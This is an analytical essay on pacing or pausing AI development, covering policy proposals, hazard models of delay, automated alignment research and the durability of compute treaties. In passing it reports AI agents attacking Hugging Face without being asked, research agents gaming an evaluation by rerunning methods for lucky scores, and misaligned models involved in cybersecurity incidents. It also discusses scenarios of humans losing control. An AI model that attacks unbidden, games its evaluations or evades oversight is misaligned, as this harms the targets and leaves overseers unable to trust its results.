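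Larsen agreed, but still thought it was worth talking to ordinary employees. In his scenario, an employee running tests during training notices that a model is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people, and stops the run. OpenAI's leaders warn DeepMind, both companies stop scaling, and they use their roughly human-level systems to work on alignment before anyone else catches up, perhaps six months later. Nobody could know in advance which employee it would be, so Larsen wanted everyone at the company to reason well about the danger.

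Wentworth doubted that outsiders could achieve this. In his experience, organisations of more than about 100 people almost never behave sanely, even if their employees do, because the people who get promoted are good at producing work that looks valuable. If a company rewards teams for passing safety tests, they will learn to pass the tests without making their models safe. He thought a request to stop publishing new capability methods was more promising, since anyone can see whether a company has published one. This was also Larsen's main immediate request of OpenAI.

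They also discussed Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to become convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. He responded by helping to fund OpenAI. Larsen accepted that convincing people of the danger is "definitely not sufficient", and said he was more hopeful about work aimed at the companies already building the most advanced systems.

### The chief executive's version

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable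 swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet's computing power.

Amodei thinks that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk by working on alignment if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical capabilities.

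This is the 2022 argument that time is most valuable just before advanced AI arrives, made by someone who thinks that point is close. He may be too dismissive of earlier delays, because theoretical work and training new researchers didn't require the models of 2026. But he has a point about experiments, since researchers can't study how a model hides its intentions until some models do.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, do more interpretability research, and test models for longer. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how AI should be used.

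His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might get in the way.
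- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Linch's arithmetic looks very different for Amodei, who can slow down thousands of people by changing his own company's plans. He argues in his essay that the people who control capability work should slow it down. Alignment researchers wouldn't have to change jobs, as they would under the 2022 proposal, so more of them could use the delay.

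His leverage has limits, though. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, every week that a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So no company wants to go first, even if all of them want a slowdown.

### What the employees asked for

Several weeks before Amodei's essay, employees of the American frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These tools would have to exist before anyone could decide to use them to slow down.

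Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, interpret the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automation. They are less sure how much automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be, and they don't know whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides.

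Fist and colleagues therefore recommend preparing now and slowing down only if automated research crosses a threshold the government has set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The time would serve both to redirect the industry's efforts and to let safety researchers catch up. Noah Smith, the blogger who published both essays, mentions improving security at biological laboratories as another use, since he fears that somebody will use AI to design a deadly virus.

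### How much slowing is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit AI self-improvement and the general pace of progress. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

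The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Dario Amodei doesn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China seems determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

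Lifland discusses several ways of slowing down, which differ greatly in how much time they would buy:

- A waiting period would stop companies from using a new, more capable model for AI research until some time after they had built it. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.
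- Delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would achieve much less. The group estimates that a six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects that this is slightly too low. Other research would continue during those six weeks.
- Limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research are the group's preferred approach.
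- Capability thresholds would block a model that had become too capable for the safety measures around it. Amodei favours these, but the group considers them the wrong method for now.

The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer waiting period rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But the pretraining example shows why the length of a pause is a poor guide to the time it buys. In Emrik's rule, m is therefore the two or three days gained rather than the six weeks of the pause.

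Critics disagree about whether even the largest of these delays would help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful operations and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. If he is right, a company could use every extra month as Amodei recommends and still fail to make it safe. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert questions whether anyone can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, although he prefers pacing to a pause.

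Political opposition may prevent a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that some readers saw it as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. A commercial motive would give legislators a reason to seek advice from people who don't stand to profit, though it wouldn't make the argument wrong.

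Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he wants to extend that lead through export controls. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

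The American lead over China may allow a longer slowdown than its size suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If the American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Even without an agreement, this could provide much of the extra year Amodei hopes for. It wouldn't provide the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, so his group wants to negotiate with China while the United States is still ahead.

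## What a bought month is worth

Amodei hopes for a year or two of delay, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. How much either delay would reduce the risk depends on how much safety researchers learn in that time and how dangerous the existing systems are in the meantime.

### State risk and step risk

Catastrophe hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. If the cumulative hazard is H, then

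chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A cumulative hazard of 0.12 is an 11% chance of catastrophe, and one of 1.386 is a 75% chance.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates with each month spent at a given level of capability. For example, a deployed model that might act against its developers has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step risk accumulates with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. Others call step risk transition risk, and Goff (2025) notes that it disappears once the new technology is established. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares AI development to a mountain climb, where both the days spent high up and the climbing itself are dangerous.

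Slowing development increases state risk and does not change step risk. Suppose existing systems have a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and developing the next generation has a total step hazard of 0.2. If development takes ten months, the cumulative hazard is 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If it takes twenty months, the cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance. A complete pause stops step risk while it lasts, but developers still face the same step afterwards.

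The slower pace reduces risk only if people use the extra time to make the systems safer. If safety research over the twenty months halved both kinds of hazard on average, the total hazard would be 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 18%.

### When waiting pays

Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, f the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w the hazard of the month itself. Waiting for a month lowers the total if

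f · A > w

This assumes that development afterwards follows the course it would have followed anyway, only a month later.

Suppose the remaining hazard is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and each year of research halves it. The first month of research reduces the hazard by 5.6%, or about 0.078. If existing systems add 0.00235 during that month, Gan's figure for the start of the period he studies, the net reduction is about 0.076. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 73%.

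Longer pauses have these effects, if the research also makes the existing systems safer as it goes on:

| Length of pause | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 75% |
| One year | 0.713 | 51% |
| Two years | 0.377 | 31% |
| Three years | 0.209 | 19% |

The first year removes 0.67 of hazard and the third removes 0.17, so bought time has diminishing returns, as money does. Researchers keep working at the same rate, but each year they halve a smaller remaining hazard.

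If the research is unproductive, f is zero, and the month adds 0.00235 of exposure with no benefit. Waiting can also do more harm than good when the research is good but comes too late. If only 0.1 of hazard lies ahead and the current model has a hazard of 0.05 a month, research that halves the danger each year removes about 0.006 in a month, while the wait adds 0.05.

### A ceiling and a deadline

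Gan's paper is about governments that want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for reaching each level of capability. They want the deadline because a rival might take the lead without it. Whether they can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control.

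At full speed, a company in the model devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. With its usual 5% of the computing power, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, as when a company studies the models it has already deployed, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety. Giving safety research all the computing power, twenty times as much, therefore makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

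The maximum hazard is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies combined, or about 1.6% a month for each. The deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

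That leaves some room for research to be less productive than Gan assumes. The halvings take all 30 months if productivity is 0.57 of the assumed level. If a government can't rule out productivity below that, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the more capable models. As a practical policy, Gan proposes learning first and developing later. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research while its models' capabilities stay the same. By the end of that year, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research and reaches every milestone exactly a year late.

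This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At 0.69, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. It is an open question whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69. Research that halves the hazard each year, as in the earlier example, falls in this range because it is about 0.67 as productive as Gan assumes.

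Knowing more about productivity would reduce the value lost to the promises. If a government could rule out productivity below the assumed value, the company could learn for seven and a half months instead of twelve and keep serving customers during development. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity would be 8%, compared with 2% under the stricter policy.

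The ceiling alone guarantees very little. A company group that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project judged that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that this would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk by the same amount. The 8.3% a month is therefore a policy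 forecast converted into an estimate of research productivity, and it uses no results from alignment labs.

Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. A lower estimate doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the danger, but it does make a month worth less. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the hazard ahead is 0.105. If research halves that hazard each year, one month of research removes about 0.006 instead of 0.078.

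The policy of learning first also depends on knowledge from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless during development, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to work.

### Early months and late months

Larsen and colleagues thought time would be most valuable just before dangerous AI arrives, and Amodei makes a similar argument. In Gan's main scenario, however, the earliest months are worth the most. A month's pause removes 0.117 of hazard at the start, but the value of a pause falls until it becomes negative near the end of month 15. By then the current model is dangerous to live with, and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

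Gan then tests the argument for waiting. In one version, research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. In another, half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete. Neither change alone makes a noticeable difference. With both changes, the best time to begin a year's pause is just after month nine. That pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

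Waiting has little advantage even under assumptions that favour it, and the model leaves out the practical danger of acting too late. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. A government that aimed to act in month nine but was half a year late would miss the best opportunity. It would also need to know which of the 18 months it was in.

### Slowing down without making progress

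*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), takes the possibility of harmful delay further, concluding that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk of existential catastrophe is typically positive and may easily be high. If some risky technology already exists, stopping growth is dangerous too. Growth can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

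In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology equally. Pacing AI is different because it slows capabilities while safety research continues or speeds up. The paper's result is therefore a good objection to stopping all technical progress but a weak one to moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

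Gan finds that a pacing rule can raise the chance of catastrophe if it brings no safety progress. In that case, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which slows capability research, would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

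A year's pause at the start, however, would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything. The simple rule doesn't hold here because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through the later stages faster when it resumes. The pause adds 0.028 of hazard while capability stands still but removes 0.201 afterwards.

It also depends on step risk being the same at any speed, which may be false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), say that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, suppose doubling the pace quadruples the monthly hazard because teams skip tests and miss warning signs. The work takes half as long, so the total step risk doubles. Slowing down would then reduce step risk even without new safety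 knowledge, and a fast catch-up after a pause could be worse than no pause.

It is unclear whether haste causes accidents or the danger lies only in what the next model turns out to be. If haste causes accidents, a slower pace is valuable in itself. Otherwise, it is justified only if the extra time produces useful research.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

So far, the only drawback of waiting has been the danger from AI itself. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) adds the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime, such as engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly chance of extinction from these other dangers. If one more year of work would raise the chance of success by 1% and the year carries a 0.1% chance of extinction,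 waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose the risk from launching starts at 80% and halves each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year. Under Binder's rule, humanity should wait about nine years, until the launch risk has fallen to 0.14%. If other dangers instead carry a 1% chance a year and the launch risk halves only every three years, humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to about 4%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

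He also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because selfish actors would accept larger gambles. A company might refuse to launch a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone but be willing to launch one with a 20% chance. A technique that cuts the danger from 40% to 20% would then cause the launch. Technical research helps in this case only if someone stops the company from treating the improved odds as a reason to launch.

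In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that occur while superintelligence is delayed, which Binder's extinction risk does not include. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves those of future generations to other work.

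His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and stops ageing. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how long people would live after a success. If they would live 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

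These limits are for a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for safer systems, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives much more cautious answers:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
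| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make the most sense when safety progress is moderately fast. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a fairly early one because the danger soon becomes small. If the risk starts at 80% and halves each year, even someone who cared only about people now alive should wait over four and a half years, longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

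The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Everyone in it has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the 40-year life expectancy. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% instead would lengthen the best wait in the last example from 4.6 years to a little over six.

Bostrom's conclusions become less favourable to delay when safety progress varies over time. In one scenario, human-level AI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by only 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, researchers can study it directly, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve months. If the starting risk is 50%, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach human-level AI as soon as possible and then pause for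 1.3 years before deploying it.

The case for hurrying in Bostrom's scenario depends on the assumption that safety work achieves little before the final system exists. If Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, the phase of slow safety progress is over and a delay now is worth more than it would be in that scenario. The plan also requires a company that has just won a race to pause for more than a year, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

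The best delay also depends on the person. Bostrom points out that old and seriously ill people should prefer an earlier launch than young people should, and that poor people should prefer an earlier launch than well-off people. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version expected people to suggest that acceleration is desirable by citing a calculation that is technically correct but assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. A reply in the thread said that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations should favour waiting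 longer than Bostrom's tables recommend. For them, the main drawback of waiting another year is the small chance that something else destroys humanity, as in Binder's model.

### How productive is safety research?

Every one of these models includes a figure for how quickly research reduces the danger, which the modelers had to assume. Some evidence has come from AI systems that do alignment research. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

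Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of retraining small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to correct one fault at a time. They chose ten faults:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion
- complying with harmful requests in disguise, known as jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in material the model processes
- seeking power
- deception
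- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw how it scored on three to five tests. They could read each other's results but never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model. An additional test, hidden from the agents, measured whether an improvement carried over to new situations.

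The best-scoring methods improved on the untrained model in the additional test for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This modestly supports Gan's assumption that safety knowledge carries over to later models, although the larger models were still far less capable than the systems Gan worries about.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human participants closed 20%.

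The comparison was unequal because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas with more time and resources.

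The more useful finding may be that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. If agents can do a large part of alignment research, estimates based on headcount are far too low for how much of it can be done in a month of delay. But the same agents can also speed up capability research, which may leave fewer months for alignment research.

In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, they raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the finished model's 72%. The score came from an automated audit that played out difficult conversations with the model, and the agents had been trying to raise that score. Their result would be more convincing if it held on an audit they hadn't been optimizing for.

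The improvements may also have come with an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by alignment training. Performance at following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the study's check for lost capability because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation itself.

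The study measures progress in test scores, while the models of delay use units of hazard, and no one knows how to convert one to the other. An 85% improvement on tests of deception might remove most of the danger from deceptive systems, or it might mean only that they behave well in situations that resemble the tests. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks, which developers would normally do.

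Faults that nobody can yet test for are a more serious limit. In Gan's scenario, research has to reduce the hazard 57-fold, which means removing more than 98% of it. If 5% of the hazard came from faults that no test detects, research guided by tests could reduce the total at most 20-fold, however many agents worked on it and however long the delay. Chen and colleagues accept that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is unknown. They also expect the harder faults to appear only during tasks that last days, so each experiment would take longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

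Anthropic has already missed a serious fault in this way. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, and it reports that one of the underlying problems, biased reasoning, has become less common in successive models. Both are progress, but the company learned what to test for from the incidents, and a delay spent improving scores on the old tests would not have prevented them.

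## Why governance may be unable to solve the problem alone

Most of the value of a delay comes from what researchers learn during it. That would matter much less if governance could make the delay permanent, since a superintelligent AI that nobody builds doesn't have to be safe. The argument against relying on this has three premises:

- Rules decide who may build AI, how fast and on what terms, but they don't supply a method for making a system safe.
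- Every restraint on AI development weakens with time.
- If a restraint fails before anyone has a method, the danger returns.

If all three are true, governance can postpone a catastrophe but can't end the danger. Alignment research can't end it alone either, because building one safe system doesn't stop other developers from building unsafe ones.

Carlsmith supports restraint but expects it to be temporary. He thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks it wouldn't hold, because "your efforts at capability restraint, in practice, will be too imperfect". The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if "we dilly-dally and do nothing for fifty years", the agreement will probably fall apart and leave everyone back where they started.

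Alexander was introducing the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which he helped write. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and spend the time on alignment. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, who co-wrote the 2022 proposal to buy time and worked on *AI 2040*, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

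### One country halting alone

A country that halts alone is protected only until a rival catches up. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. In April 2026, the China specialist Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the gap was "several months or more". ChinaTalk estimated it at six to seven months.

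If American companies stopped developing new models today, Chinese developers could keep copying existing ones, so they might catch up in roughly the time they are now behind. Moving ahead would be slower because they would have no more advanced models to copy, though nobody has tested how fast they would advance on their own.

China's position looks weaker when measured by computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, they hope to use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep their models one or two years behind instead of four or five. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead through a halt of a few months, but probably not through one of several years.

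### How a cap on computing power erodes

An agreement among all the leading countries could last longer. Most proposals for one would limit computing power, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computing power.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a dangerous run will fit under the cap after about 25 months. If it falls by a factor of six, this will happen after about 15 months.

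Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time and a dangerous system initially needs K times more than the cap allows, the cap works for

h · log₂(K)

| Halving time | Fall in computing power needed over three years | A cap at a tenth lasts | A cap at a hundredth lasts |
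|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

A threefold yearly fall is close to the central estimate, and a sixfold fall is slightly faster than the fast end of the interval. Making a cap ten times stricter adds the same amount of time whatever its starting level, so the returns here are also logarithmic.

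The same calculation applies to a rival with fewer chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. But the group imagined China gathering 10% of the world total in a single national project while the leading American company had 15 to 20%. If the two started with equally good algorithms and the American company stopped improving, a halving time of eight months would let the Chinese project close that gap in five to eight months.

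Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up with better algorithms, but it would eventually restrict ordinary equipment. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after nine years five chips could do what had taken 100,000. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that long. If it does, Alexander says, agreements that don't rely on trust will become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

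A pause might itself slow the erosion, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and a cap would leave them with less computing power. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one reader said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another thought that heavily restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if work on algorithms continued. Automated AI research could instead speed up the erosion.

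Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. But he calls the difficulty of policing algorithms a serious and "potentially fatal" barrier to pauses lasting decades.

One reader in the discussion wanted to restrict algorithms too, by limiting what researchers may publish and teach. The United States has restricted publication about sensitive military radar since the Second World War, so such rules can last. The reader's proposal would keep Chinese officials in American laboratories at all times, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

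Stopping secret research would also take a great deal of surveillance. An inspector can count a data centre's buildings in a satellite photograph, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. Carlsmith finds the monitoring needed for high confidence that such research had stopped "extremely scary in itself".

### Hidden chips and broken agreements

Some chips would escape any inspection. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips by inspecting large data centres and following sales records. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after about four years the hidden 1.5% could match what all the other chips could do on the day of the agreement.

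The AI Futures Project gives a longer estimate of more than a decade, but for the harder task of using the hidden chips to produce an intelligence explosion that gives one side a decisive advantage. A secret project would also have trouble hiring people and running large experiments. Even so, a treaty would need to be very different if the deadline were four years rather than ten.

Governments may also leave an agreement openly. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A new leader may not share the fears that produced an agreement, or may find it has become too burdensome.

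If an agreement has the same chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving falls quickly:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |

The scenario's ten-year delay could succeed more often than not with a fairly fragile treaty. The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative, Plan S, which would aim for a delay of more than 25 years and need a much sturdier treaty. The group thinks Plan S might be better than its main proposal.

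### Whether the United States and China would agree

Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, doubts that the United States and China will sign an enforceable agreement under present conditions. The United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by domestic law. In Chatham House's view, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

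Other institutions are poorly placed to compel action. The United Nations generally can't override governments on technology, and seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what companies tell them. Chatham House also thinks governments are losing the shared facts they would need to agree on how dangerous AI is or whether someone has broken the rules. It expects a durable system to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

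Alexander is more hopeful about China's incentives because China is behind, so an agreement that kept both countries level would improve its position. Its government may also worry about social disruption and loss of control. But Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Such a government would give up less by accepting a ban on superintelligence, but it might also see less reason to submit to inspections.

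Verification may not require as much access as Chatham House assumes. The AI Futures Project proposes devices that monitor what a data centre is doing. The initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. But the group's scenario also calls for companies to publish their training methods. An evaluator at METR says in *Total research transparency would be nice* that full transparency would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects more limited transparency.

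IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare verification measures. The two governments would then at least have terms ready to sign if a crisis changed their minds. Kokotajlo's team estimates only a 5 to 20% chance of anything like its main plan happening.

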